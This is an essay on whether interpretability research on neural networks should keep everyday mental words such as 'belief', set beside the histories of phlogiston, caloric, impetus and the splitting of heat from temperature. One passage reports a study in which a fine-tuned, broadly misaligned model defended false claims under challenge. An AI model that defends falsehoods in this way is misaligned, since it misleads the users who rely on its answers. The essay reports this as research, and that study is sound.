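# Everyday Mental Concepts in the Study of Neural Networks, and the Concepts Earlier Science Abandoned

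## What the question is and what it assumes

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and how that produces its behaviour. Researchers in the field work with numbers, but they often describe their findings in the words of everyday psychology, such as beliefs, memories, representations and emotions. Some philosophers and scientists argue that these words block understanding, as phlogiston once did in chemistry and caloric in the physics of heat, and that new theoretical terms must replace them. Others answer that sciences have often kept everyday concepts and made them more precise.

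The choice of words comes up in ordinary laboratory work. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave the LLaMA-2 language models short factual sentences, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and recorded the numbers the models computed for each one. In the larger models, they found a direction in the space of those numbers that separates true sentences from false ones. A direction they derived from comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" also sorted correct from incorrect Spanish translations with more than 95 per cent accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?*, a 2026 recheck, repeated the test with a classifier that used only the words. It scored 0.49, about what guessing would give, so wording does not explain the result.

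Should a researcher call this direction the model's belief? Like a belief, it varies with the truth of a sentence and, as a further experiment showed, affects what the model outputs. But Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial sentences, and they concede that they cannot distinguish truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a possible explanation of how such a direction arises. It starts from the hypothesis that true statements in ordinary text tend to appear near other true statements, so a network predicts text better if it tracks whether the statements it is processing are true. On that account, the separation between true and false statements can arise "without any built-in semantics".

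Three years after the original finding, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) faced the same decision in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* and addressed it in a footnote. They use "beliefs" as shorthand for a combination of measurements: what the direction shows, how often the model defends a claim under challenge, and whether it reasons from the claim afterwards. They do not claim that the model literally holds beliefs. Much of the dispute is about whether such a footnote is enough.

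### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network is a long calculation done in stages called layers. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through the layers and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same for every sentence. Activations are the numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input, so they differ from sentence to sentence. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) concentrates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activations at each layer for a single piece of text.

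Three numbers are enough to see how a direction works. Suppose that a toy network produces these activations:

| Sentence | Activation | Score on the direction (0, −2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (4, 1, 3) | 7 |
| Rome is in Italy | (2, 1, 5) | 13 |
| Paris is in Spain | (4, 3, 0) | −6 |
| Rome is in Egypt | (2, 3, 2) | 0 |

The average of the true sentences is (3, 1, 4) and the average of the false ones is (3, 3, 1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (0, −2, 3). The first number, which in this toy example only distinguishes Paris from Rome, cancels out.

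A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Here it multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. For "Paris is in France", this gives 0 × 4 − 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 7. The probe classifies a statement as true if its score is above 3.5, halfway between the scores of the two averages. Marks and Tegmark computed their direction in essentially this way. Poulis and colleagues use the more common logistic regression, which searches for the direction that best separates the labelled examples. With either method, the researcher chooses the property and supplies the labels beforehand, so a probe for truth can't reveal a property that nobody thought to look for.

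Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or removing it, to see how the output changes. Adding (0, −2, 3) to the activation for "Paris is in Spain" gives (4, 1, 3), the activation for "Paris is in France", so the later layers of the toy network would process the false sentence as if it were the true one. Steering is less exact in real networks. Marks and Tegmark measured its effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false sentences TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In the LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion weights, a direction from sentences about cities reached 0.85 on Spanish translations, and 0.97 when they pushed true sentences towards false. A direction derived from likely and unlikely text still reached 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor guide to truth on several of their datasets. They could not explain this. Steering gives good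 evidence that a direction affects the output, but it doesn't settle what the direction should be called.

Probes start with a human concept and look for it in the network. Other methods start with the activations and try to break them into parts, which researchers call features. A feature is usually a direction, and researchers often label it with a human word. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that one neuron commonly responds to several different things, which makes single neurons poor candidates for features. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which can work as long as only a few are active at a time.

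A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network for unpacking them. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few entries. With a dictionary of five directions for the three-number space, it might rebuild (4, 1, 3) as four times (1, 0, 0) plus once (0, 1, 3) and leave the other three entries at zero. The entries have no names, so a person or another AI system looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and writes a label, which brings back everyday words. The rebuilding also loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries. When the experimenters replaced the real activations with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

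"Feature" has no agreed definition. *What the hell is a representation anyway*, an essay on the field's vocabulary, points out that researchers use the word both for properties of the input, such as the fur of a cat in a photograph, and for parts of the network that respond to such properties. So even a fairly new technical term can be unclear. Sharkey and colleagues regard this lack of clarity as an open problem, though they say confused concepts can be useful in practice.

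### Folk concepts and what sciences do with them

A folk concept is one that a science takes from everyday thought or older learning and uses without defining it. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. For example, we might say that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, many philosophers hold that common sense gives beliefs two sorts of property. The first is causal, in that certain circumstances produce beliefs, and beliefs combine with desires to produce action. The second is that beliefs are about something, such as the rain.

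Calling the truth direction a belief therefore means more than that it correlates with truth. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers the view that mental states are whatever best explains sufficiently complex behaviour. On this view, belief and desire require each other, so a language model might have internal representations of the world and still lack beliefs because it has no desires.

Scientists sometimes drop a folk concept because nothing in the world fits it. This is called elimination. For example, modern accounts of mental disorder contain nothing that one could sensibly identify with a demon. The opposite outcome is retention. Physicists came to identify light with a form of electromagnetic radiation and revised much of what people had believed about it, but they never concluded that light did not exist.

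Explication, which lies between the two, is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's name for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round under its own gravity and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets. Carnap asked that the new concept be similar to the old one in its intended uses, exact, fruitful for theory and, other things being equal, simple. He allowed considerable departures from everyday usage where they were useful.

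Splitting divides one inherited concept into several that obey different laws, as when physicists separated heat from temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology* describes a smaller example from Carnap's work. When scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, they may mean that the hypothesis is now likely to be true, or that the evidence has made it likelier than before. If the two meanings are mixed, apparently harmless assumptions lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Separating the meanings avoids this result.

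The boundaries between these outcomes are not sharp. Doctors gave up the word "consumption" but not the disease, which they now call tuberculosis. Weeds exist, yet botany has no use for the category, because what counts as a weed depends on what the gardener wants. A science that "gave up" a concept may therefore have given up the word, the classification or the thing. Philosophers also disagree about how to describe the cases. W. V. O. Quine held that explication is elimination, while Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with an exact scientific one changes the subject.

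### The argument from history and three claims inside it

In short, the argument is that sciences advanced by giving up inherited concepts, and mental words are inherited, so the study of networks should give them up. Paul Churchland made a similar argument about the human mind in 1981. He reasoned that folk physics, folk biology and folk epidemiology all proved radically mistaken, and that the mind is a harder subject than any of theirs, so folk psychology is unlikely to be the exception. But "light" and "planet" are also inherited words, and science still uses them, so the first premise needs a closer look.

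The conclusion is also ambiguous, because people who accept it may have any of three complaints in mind. One is that mental words don't refer to anything when applied to networks. Whether this is true depends largely on what it takes for a belief to exist. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes a range of philosophical positions. Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs correspond directly to physical items in the brain. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well. Churchland denies that beliefs exist. A network that stored nothing resembling separate beliefs would have no beliefs by Fodor's standard, but might have them by Dennett's. Goedecke defends describing AI systems in everyday mental terms because it is useful, and notes that nobody knows which patterns in a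 human brain correspond to "obsequious" either.

Another complaint is that the words name something but blur distinctions that matter. Sturgeon and colleagues may provide an example, because the measurements they group under "belief" do not always rise together. They trained copies of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, in several ways. Copies trained to adopt a historical figure's worldview defended that figure's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time when challenged. A copy that had become broadly misaligned, or prone to harmful answers on many subjects, defended false claims 56 per cent of the time. The score from a probe of the model's internal state, on a scale from 0 (the average false statement) to 1 (the average true one), had risen by only 0.12 in the first group and by 0.28 in the misaligned copy. The two tests used different false claims, so the comparison is rough. Still, if behaviour can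 change without a matching change in internal state, using one word for both may hide what a researcher most needs to know. The remedy would be to split the concept, which would not require denying that it names something.

The remaining complaint is that inherited words lead researchers to look for the wrong things. Even a word that names something real and defines it exactly could draw attention away from what most determines a network's output. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a quantity into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A search for the steps a person would take would have missed it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises a related concern about the assumption that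 single units store human concepts, and calls for falsifiable hypotheses instead of stories based on striking images and human biases.

This last complaint is hard to test because a failed search has more than one explanation. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders usually lack a small set of entries for the concept a researcher wants. The network may not divide things up that way, or the autoencoder may be at fault. Autoencoders trained on general text generally had no good entries for the refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them.

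## Phlogiston, caloric and impetus: concepts that were dropped

Chemists once explained burning with phlogiston, physicists explained heat with caloric, and medieval scholars explained the flight of an arrow with impetus. These concepts now appear in textbooks only as history, so they are the standard examples for anyone who wants science to abandon an inherited concept. How well they support the case against mental words depends on what each one explained, why scientists gave it up, and whether it came from everyday thought.

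### Phlogiston

In the 1660s the German chemist Johann Joachim Becher proposed that things burn because they contain an oily kind of earth, which escapes in the fire. Around 1700 Georg Ernst Stahl, a professor of medicine and chemistry at Halle, developed the idea and called the substance phlogiston, after a Greek word for flame. Stahl thought that wood was a combination of ash and phlogiston, and that burning released the phlogiston and left the ash.

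The theory also covered metals. When lead or tin is heated in air, its surface turns into a dull powder, which chemists called a calx. Stahl held that a metal is a calx combined with phlogiston, so forming a calx (calcination) was a kind of burning. Heating a calx with charcoal gives back the metal. Charcoal burns so completely that chemists thought it must be rich in phlogiston, which it could pass to the calx. They thought a candle under a glass went out because the enclosed air could absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston. *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea* notes that chemists also used phlogiston to explain acidity, breathing and plant growth. The geologist James Hutton described a phlogiston cycle, in which plants took it up as a sort of fixed sunlight and some of it ended up underground as coal.

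Stahl's theory was hard to square with the fact that metals get heavier when they turn into a calx, because on his account they lose phlogiston in the process. A few chemists replied that phlogiston had negative weight. Others, more sensibly, conceded that the metal also absorbs something from the air as it gives off phlogiston.

Antoine Lavoisier measured how much air mercury absorbs when heated, and reported the quantities in his 1789 textbook. He put four ounces of mercury into a glass flask whose long neck opened under a bell jar, so that the mercury was in contact with only about 50 cubic inches of air. He then kept it close to boiling for twelve days. Red specks appeared on the surface on the second day and stopped increasing after about a week. At the end, between 42 and 43 cubic inches of air remained. This air put out a flame, and animals suffocated in it within seconds. The red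 powder, the calx of mercury, weighed 45 grains.

Next he heated the powder more strongly in a small retort. It turned back into 41½ grains of liquid mercury and gave off 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a taper burned with dazzling light. This matched the volume that the mercury had earlier taken out of the air. The weights also agreed. The powder lost 3½ grains when it became metal again, and Lavoisier estimated that the gas weighed about half a grain per cubic inch, or 3½ to 4 grains in all. When he mixed the gas with the 42 cubic inches of spent air, the result behaved like ordinary air. He had to repeat the experiment several times to save all the air and all the powder, and he says that he sometimes reports several runs as one, so the figures may agree better than those from any single run would have.

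The effect was larger with iron. He expected 100 grains of iron, burned in the purer gas, to produce 135 or 136 grains of product and use up 70 cubic inches of gas. That much gas weighs 35 grains, at half a grain per cubic inch.

The mercury calx raised another difficulty for Stahl, since it became metal with no charcoal present. Lavoisier's earlier *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle Which Combines with Metals* compared heating the calx with and without charcoal. He heated one ounce with powdered charcoal, or in what he called the customary expression, "with the addition of phlogiston", and another ounce by itself. The second ounce needed a higher temperature, but after two and a half hours all of it had turned into mercury. If a metal is calx plus phlogiston, that phlogiston must have come from somewhere, and phlogiston chemists could answer that it came from the surrounding air. Joseph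 Priestley, who had independently obtained the gas released when the calx was heated alone, called it dephlogisticated air, meaning air that had lost its phlogiston and could therefore take up more than usual from a flame. Lavoisier came to call its essential ingredient oxygen, and he treated both burning and calcination as combination with it.

Chemists could not decide between these accounts by weight alone. In 1784 the English chemist Henry Cavendish observed that adding dephlogisticated air to a body comes to the same thing as taking away its phlogiston and adding water. In effect, he regarded the gas as water that lacks phlogiston. Lavoisier's figures for iron show why the two accounts give the same weight. On the oxygen theory, 100 grains of iron combine with 35 grains of oxygen to make 135 grains of calx. If the iron instead contains 4 grains of phlogiston, these leave the metal and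 join the 35 grains of gas to form 39 grains of water, which combines with the remaining 96 grains of metal. The total is again 135 grains, whatever amount of phlogiston one assumes.

### Whether chemists gave up phlogiston too early

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang has made Cavendish central to a dispute about this episode. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang (2010) argues that European chemists did not go over to Lavoisier suddenly or almost unanimously, and that no standard theory of scientific method could explain it if they had. Cavendish kept phlogiston because he thought it explained the phenomena "at least as well" as Lavoisier's theory.

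Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, defends something closer to the traditional story. In a 1993 book, he grants that the two theories were roughly equal at first, but argues that the phlogiston theory could not account for the evidence of the 1780s. His main example is the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan, who proposed that a calx contains either water or "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), depending on the temperature at which it formed. But nobody could extract fixed air from a calx at any temperature unless the calx contained carbon as an impurity. Kirwan's theory became convoluted, and he eventually abandoned it.

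Chang accepts this account of Kirwan but denies that it settles the matter, because Cavendish's version never had the ambiguity about water and fixed air. He also points to errors in Lavoisier's theory. Lavoisier believed that oxygen made acids acidic, and named it accordingly. Hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen, but when chemists failed to extract any, Lavoisier expected better techniques to succeed. He also thought that the heat of a fire came from oxygen gas, which released it while condensing into a solid or liquid. Yet gunpowder burns well without air, using oxygen from a solid, and burning carbon gives off plenty of heat although its product is a gas. Chang concludes that it is difficult to say which theory fitted the facts worse.

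In later work Chang goes further and argues that chemists should have kept phlogiston, and that chemistry would have gained from it. *Lost in innovation*, a forum post prompted by his book, makes the bolder claim that Lavoisier's followers delayed the understanding of energy and electrons in chemistry by decades when they discarded phlogiston. The idea has some merit, since chemists now describe the oxidation of a metal as a loss of electrons, so in a sense the metal does lose something. But electrons were unknown until the 1890s, and nobody can test whether phlogiston would have led chemists to them sooner. Chang's critics add that phlogiston chemists disagreed too much to have had a single system that others could have preserved.

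Hricko (2017) argues in *Scientific Rationality* that it was rational to drop phlogiston but would also have been rational to keep it, because several leading phlogiston chemists had identified it with hydrogen, and that identification was fairly well established by the early nineteenth century. On this account, chemists could have said either that phlogiston does not exist or that it exists and is hydrogen, without disagreeing about what substance they were handling. This seems the most convincing reading, and it makes phlogiston a less clear example of elimination than its reputation suggests.

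Kitcher argued that the vocabulary of phlogiston named something real on some occasions and not on others. When Priestley wrote about breathing the dephlogisticated air he had collected, he was talking about oxygen, because that was what he had collected. When he used the same phrase for whatever remains after phlogiston has left the air, he was talking about nothing, because no such process occurs. This explains how Priestley could report true discoveries in the language of a false theory. But a scientist often has the sample and the theory in mind at once. If Priestley writes that a candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air because the air can take up so much phlogiston, it is hard to say which way he is using the phrase, and Kitcher needs a way to tell the two uses apart.

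*Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) agrees that some central terms of the phlogiston theory can count as referring, but puts more weight on the relations the theory described, some of which were correct. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, also find that much of the structure of the phlogiston theory carried over to the oxygen theory. Stahl had classed burning and calcination as one kind of process, and the recovery of a metal with charcoal as its reverse. Chemists kept that classification after they changed their minds about which substance moves and in which direction.

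### Caloric

Lavoisier's own system contained a substance just as hard to observe as phlogiston. In the attack on phlogiston that he read to the French Academy of Sciences in 1783, he also proposed that heat comes from a subtle fluid. The fluid was named caloric in 1787, and he later listed it near the top of his table of elements, beside light.

Caloric was supposed to repel itself, be attracted to ordinary matter, and be impossible to create or destroy. According to the theory, a metal bar expands when heated because caloric pushes its particles apart, and tea cools because caloric spreads from the hot cup, where it is dense, to the cooler room. A solid was thought to melt when it took in enough caloric, and to become a gas when it took in still more. Chemists had previously paid little attention to why substances melt and boil, so the theory gave them a new subject to study as well as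 explaining familiar facts.

The caloric theory also led to correct results that it had not been designed to produce. Isaac Newton had calculated the speed of sound in air as the square root of pressure divided by density. For air at 0°C, with a pressure of 101,325 pascals and a density of 1.293 kilograms per cubic metre, this gives 280 metres per second, but the true speed is about 331. Newton had assumed that the temperature of the air stays constant as a sound wave passes. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who believed in caloric, saw that the wave squeezes the air too quickly for heat to escape, so the air warms up and its pressure rises further. His correction multiplies the pressure in Newton's formula by a property of the gas that is about 1.4 for air, which raises the result to 331.

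In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used caloric to work out how much work a steam engine could do. He reasoned that caloric does work by passing from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, just as water does work by falling through a mill, and that none of it is used up on the way. From this he derived a limit on the work any engine can get out of a given amount of heat, and showed that the limit depends only on the two temperatures. Engineers still rely on this limit, although the premise about caloric is false.

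Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, published the best-known evidence against caloric in 1798. While supervising the manufacture of cannon, he noticed that boring the barrels produced heat for as long as the boring continued. If caloric were a substance that could not be created, the metal would hold only a limited amount and should eventually run out, but it showed no sign of doing so. Still, Rumford's contemporaries argued about the accuracy of his measurements, and most did not regard the result as a threat to the theory.

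James Joule established how much work produces a given amount of heat, which Rumford had not done. In one series of experiments, he used falling weights to turn a paddle wheel in a container of water and measured how much the water warmed. In 1850 he reported that a one-pound weight has to fall 772 feet (the modern value is about 778) to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. He got similar figures when he produced the heat by other kinds of friction. If a fixed amount of work always produces a fixed amount of heat, then work creates heat, so heat cannot be a substance that is impossible to create.

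In the same year the German physicist Rudolf Clausius showed how much of Carnot's reasoning physicists could keep. They had to replace the conservation of heat with the conservation of energy. If an engine takes in 100 units of heat and does 20 units of work, Carnot would have expected all 100 units to reach the condenser. On Clausius's account only 80 do, because the other 20 have become work. Carnot's limit survives the change, as do Laplace's correction and several equations for the steady flow of heat. Schurz and Votsis find the same kind of structural continuity here as they did with phlogiston. Physicists also kept the word "heat", which they had by then separated from temperature. Caloric lingered in popular books, and one guide to everyday science still used it to explain heat in 1880.

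Physicists got good results from the concept of caloric for half a century, although no such substance exists. The concept may also have made them slower to accept Rumford's evidence, but Carnot's successful use of it counts against the claim that it simply blocked understanding.

### Impetus

Aristotle taught that a moving thing needs something to keep it moving. Nothing visible pushes an arrow after it leaves the bow, so medieval scholars concluded that the bow gives the arrow an internal force, the impetus, which carries it forward and gradually runs out. Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher in Paris, proposed a version in which a heavier or faster body had more impetus and only resistance wore it down. The theory fits ordinary experience, where anything people throw or roll comes to a stop.

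No single experiment led physicists to abandon impetus. Galileo reasoned that a ball rolls further on a smoother level surface, and would never stop on a perfectly smooth one. Friction therefore slows the ball, which needs no internal supply of impetus to keep going. Newton generalized this into what is now called the law of inertia: a body continues at constant speed in a straight line unless an outside force acts on it. Buridan's combination of matter and speed survives in modified form as momentum, which is mass multiplied by velocity, but momentum is a measure of a body's motion rather than a force that sustains it. Momentum also has a direction, which only an outside force can change.

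Three centuries after Newton, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, tested whether students had absorbed this. The students were shown drawings of curved tubes, seen from above, and asked to draw the path a metal ball would follow after being shot out of the end. The right answer is a straight line, because no wall pushes the ball sideways once it has left the tube. The figures here come from *Naive physics*, a Christian Science Monitor report on the study from the same year. Of the 47 students, 15 had never taken physics, 22 had taken a course in high school and 10 had taken at least one in college. For a C-shaped tube, 33 per cent drew a path that went on curving, and for a spiral tube, 51 per cent did. For a ball whirled on a string that is suddenly released, 30 per cent also drew a curved path.

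Some of the students said in interviews that the curve of the tube gives the ball a "momentum" that bends its path and gradually wears off. They had learned Newton's word but used it for something much closer to Buridan's idea, which suggests that changing a vocabulary may not be enough to change how people think. The researchers warned that physics lessons may give students no more than "new terminology" for mistaken beliefs.

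McCloskey (1983), in *Naive Theories of Motion*, concluded that people acquire from experience a well-developed theory of motion that resembles the medieval theory of impetus. When he had 13 people think aloud about problems involving motion, he classed 11 as believers in impetus. The work strongly influenced education, where, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, finding and correcting wrong intuitions is still treated as a main task of teaching.

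But people can give wrong answers without holding a theory. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, reasoned that someone who applies a general theory should ignore details irrelevant to it. In their first experiment, they gave 60 people several versions of the tube problem, along with problems about a cliff, a pendulum and a rocket. For example, they turned the tube so that the ball came out pointing down the page, or added a straight section at the start. Some people drew the path and others chose it from a set of pictures, and some saw a moving picture. Differences in the display and in how people answered affected both their predictions and their explanations. Cooke and Breedin found little evidence of a stored impetus theory and concluded that people put their answers together on the spot, from whatever the problem brings to mind.

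Other experiments support the same conclusion. People make fewer mistakes when the tube is a garden hose with running water. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults judge better when they watch the ball move than when they see still pictures. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube problem to children aged four and up. The youngest did as well as college students, while school-age children were more likely to draw a curve. If the mistake came from a theory that everyone forms in early childhood and some people later correct, the youngest should have done worst.

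Acting on a moving object may also draw on different abilities from predicting its path. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, Jennings and Davies (2017) divided about 70 students into three groups. One group saw a drawing of a spiral tube and drew the path a ball would take as it came out. Another looked at a real tube and chose from six printed paths, and the third had to catch the ball. The catchers were much more accurate than the other two groups. The groups were not scored in quite the same way, though, because a catcher counted as correct if the hand came within an inch of the true path, while any curve on paper counted as wrong. Jennings and Davies had also expected the group that saw the real tube to do better than the group that had only the drawing, but it did not. In an earlier experiment, however, people pushed a puck through a curved channel, and a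 quarter of them did it in a way that suggests they expected it to keep curving.

The original percentages may not describe students today either. In *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022) put the tube question to 214 students who had already been taught about forces. These students drew curved paths less often than those in 1980, and the frequency varied between groups. On a similar question about a pendulum, an older study had found impetus-like answers in 63 per cent of students. Robertson and colleagues found them in 14.5 per cent, even with a generous way of counting. They leave open whether the drop reflects better teaching or their sample, which probably had too many students from wealthy families. Hubbard (2022) describes a continuing disagreement over whether belief in impetus is an implicit theory or just a rule of thumb.

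### Expert posits and everyday concepts

Phlogiston and caloric were posits, things a theory assumes to exist in order to explain what people observe, and experts introduced them. Nobody grew up believing that charcoal is rich in phlogiston, or that tea cools because it contains a fluid that repels itself. People who used the words had learned them from chemists. Comparisons between mental words and phlogiston usually overlook where the abandoned concepts came from.

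Lavoisier drew a similar distinction when he reformed the language of chemistry. In his textbook he kept "water", "ice" and "air" in their ordinary senses out of respect for long custom, even though chemists had just discovered that water is a compound and air a mixture. But he felt free to reject terms that recent philosophers had introduced if they encouraged mistakes. "Caloric" was the sort of unambiguous term that reformers of scientific language ask for, but the fluid it named didn't exist. Lavoisier and his colleagues preferred it to "heat" because "heat" already meant the sensation of warmth, and they wanted a separate word for its cause.

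Everyday thought did play some part in these theories. Burning wood looks as if something is leaving it. Howard Margolis, whose work Chang discusses, argues that this intuition became a habit of thought that made it hard for chemists to give up phlogiston. Chang replies that their reluctance seems puzzling only if one forgets the weaknesses of Lavoisier's theory, including caloric. Boantza and Gal quote James St John, who translated the new chemical vocabulary into English in 1788. He accepted oxygen but thought that the matter of heat was the same thing "whether we call it phlogiston, caloric, or in plain English, fire". A common idea of fire as a kind of stuff may well lie behind both phlogiston and caloric. But the claims that experiments refuted were ones that experts had added to this idea, such as that a metal is a compound of calx and phlogiston, or that the total amount of heat never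 changes. Chemists and physicists still use the ordinary words "fire" and "heat".

Unlike phlogiston and caloric, impetus has roots in everyday thinking. Scholars wrote the formal theory, but students who had never heard of Buridan also drew curved paths. Impetus is therefore the only one of these dropped concepts that belongs to folk physics, which Churchland counted among the failures that should make us doubt folk psychology. This makes it the only example here of the right kind for extending the lesson to belief, and psychologists still disagree about whether the folk version is a theory at all.

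## Heat, fish and gene: concepts that were redefined or split

Physicists gave up caloric but kept the word "heat". They use it more narrowly than the first people to use thermometers did, because the Scottish chemist Joseph Black divided the older concept in two. Zoologists kept the word "fish" but stopped applying it to whales. Biologists still use "gene", although they have defined it in several conflicting ways.

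### One concept for heat and temperature

The Accademia del Cimento, a small group of experimenters in Florence between 1657 and 1667, was the first to study heat systematically. Its members used sealed glass thermometers containing alcohol. Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento* reports that the type they preferred for the weather read 13.5 degrees in melting ice and usually reached about 40 in the summer sun.

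In a 1983 study of the academy's work, the psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey concluded that its members had a single concept where physicists now have two, heat (an amount) and temperature (an intensity). In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (1988), Carey explains the difference with cups of water. Two cups at the same temperature hold twice as much heat as one, but mixing a cup at 80°F with a cup at 100°F gives water at 90°F, not 180°F. The academy's "degree of heat" sometimes meant the amount and sometimes the intensity. Its members never measured the two separately or looked for a law connecting them.

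Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, describes an experiment that illustrates how heat and temperature were confused. In 1667 the academy wanted to find "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted", so its members melted some tin, added it to water and measured how much the water warmed. But the warming depends on the amount of tin as well as its temperature.

The academy's use of one word does not prove that it had one concept. People with a single word might lack one of the two concepts, or they might have both and believe that heat and temperature always rise and fall together. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, therefore look at how scientists use a concept. Scientists have two concepts if they explain some things by heat and others by temperature, and have laws that relate the two. Black met this standard and the academy did not. He asked separately how much heat it takes to melt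 snow and at what temperature snow melts. Smith and colleagues follow the historian Thomas Kuhn in denying that the older concept was confused in itself. It served the academy's theory well enough and caused trouble only when people applied it to cases that the theory didn't fit.

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) was less sure. In a letter to Carey, he pointed out that everyone knows a little cold water hardly cools a lot of hot water, and that this is hard to understand without separating how much from how hot. "How then did they manage to remain confused?" he asked. One possible answer is that the academy rarely did such experiments. Fenby lists only three in which its members measured heat by how much it warmed water, and they left all three out of their published report. McCarthy's interest was in artificial intelligence. He believed that every concept outside mathematics is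 somewhat confused, so an intelligent program would have to be able to use confused concepts and amend them when the confusion was discovered.

### How Black separated them

Everything left in the same room long enough gives the same reading on a thermometer. The Dutch scientists Herman Boerhaave and Pieter van Musschenbroek inferred from this that equal volumes of gold, air and feathers in the room contain equal amounts of heat. Black, in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, objected that they were "confounding the quantity of heat in different bodies with its general strength or intensity".

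His evidence came from an experiment by Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit, the thermometer maker, who had mixed water with mercury. Black explained the result with round numbers. Take equal volumes of water at 100 degrees and mercury at 150. If mercury behaved like water, the mixture would settle at 125, but it settles at 120. The mercury has lost 30 degrees and the water has gained only 20, although the heat that left the one went into the other. The same amount of heat therefore changes the temperature of mercury more than that of water. In Black's terms, mercury has a smaller capacity for heat. (Modern measurements make the difference larger than Fahrenheit found.)

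Ice was an even clearer case. Black argued that ice at its melting point needs much more heat to become water than people assumed. If it needed only a little, every thaw would melt the winter's snow within minutes and cause floods that would sweep everything away, but snow takes weeks to melt. He then put a lump of ice into an equal quantity of water at 176°F (80°C), and the mixture ended up no warmer than water that is about to freeze.

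Giunta (2003), in *Black latent heat*, supplies the modern values needed to check this. A gram of water gives off 4.18 joules for each degree Celsius it cools, and a gram of ice takes in 333.5 joules as it melts. Suppose that there are 100 grams of each, with the ice at 0°C:

- Cooling the water from 80°C to 0°C releases 100 × 80 × 4.18 = 33,440 joules.
- Melting the ice takes 100 × 333.5 = 33,350 joules.
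- The remaining 90 joules warm the 200 grams of water by about 0.1°C.

If the cold 100 grams had been water at 0°C instead of ice, the mixture would have settled at 40°C. So the ice absorbs more than 33,000 joules while its temperature stays at 0°C. Someone with a single concept for heat and temperature would have to say that the ice both gained heat and did not.

Black called the heat that disappears in this way latent heat, and he measured it by hanging equal masses of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. If the water warms by 14°F in an hour and the ice takes ten hours to melt, the ice must have absorbed enough heat to warm the same mass of water by 140°F. The modern figure is 144°F. Fahrenheit had also noticed the reverse effect. Water can stay liquid several degrees below its freezing point if nobody disturbs it, but when someone shakes the vessel, some of the water suddenly turns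 to ice and the thermometer rises.

Black was inclined to think that heat was a substance, and he often wrote of "the matter of heat". But according to Fenby, he also emphasized that one could measure heat without knowing what it was. His distinction therefore survived when physicists gave up caloric.

### Thermometers before there was a theory of temperature

Black trusted his thermometers, though nobody at the time could say exactly what they measured. A mercury thermometer is accurate if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. Checking this requires comparing the expansion with the temperature, which takes a thermometer already known to be accurate. In *Inventing Temperature*, Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, meaning measurement that relies on a law of nature.

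The difficulty was also practical, because thermometers containing different liquids gave different readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces some of the figures. Makers marked mercury, alcohol and water thermometers to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

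The fixed points at the ends of the scale raised a similar question. In 1693, according to the NYU notes, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standards. Makers later settled on freezing and boiling water, yet many people in the eighteenth century believed that water froze at a lower temperature in cold countries. Nobody could rule this out without a thermometer they trusted.

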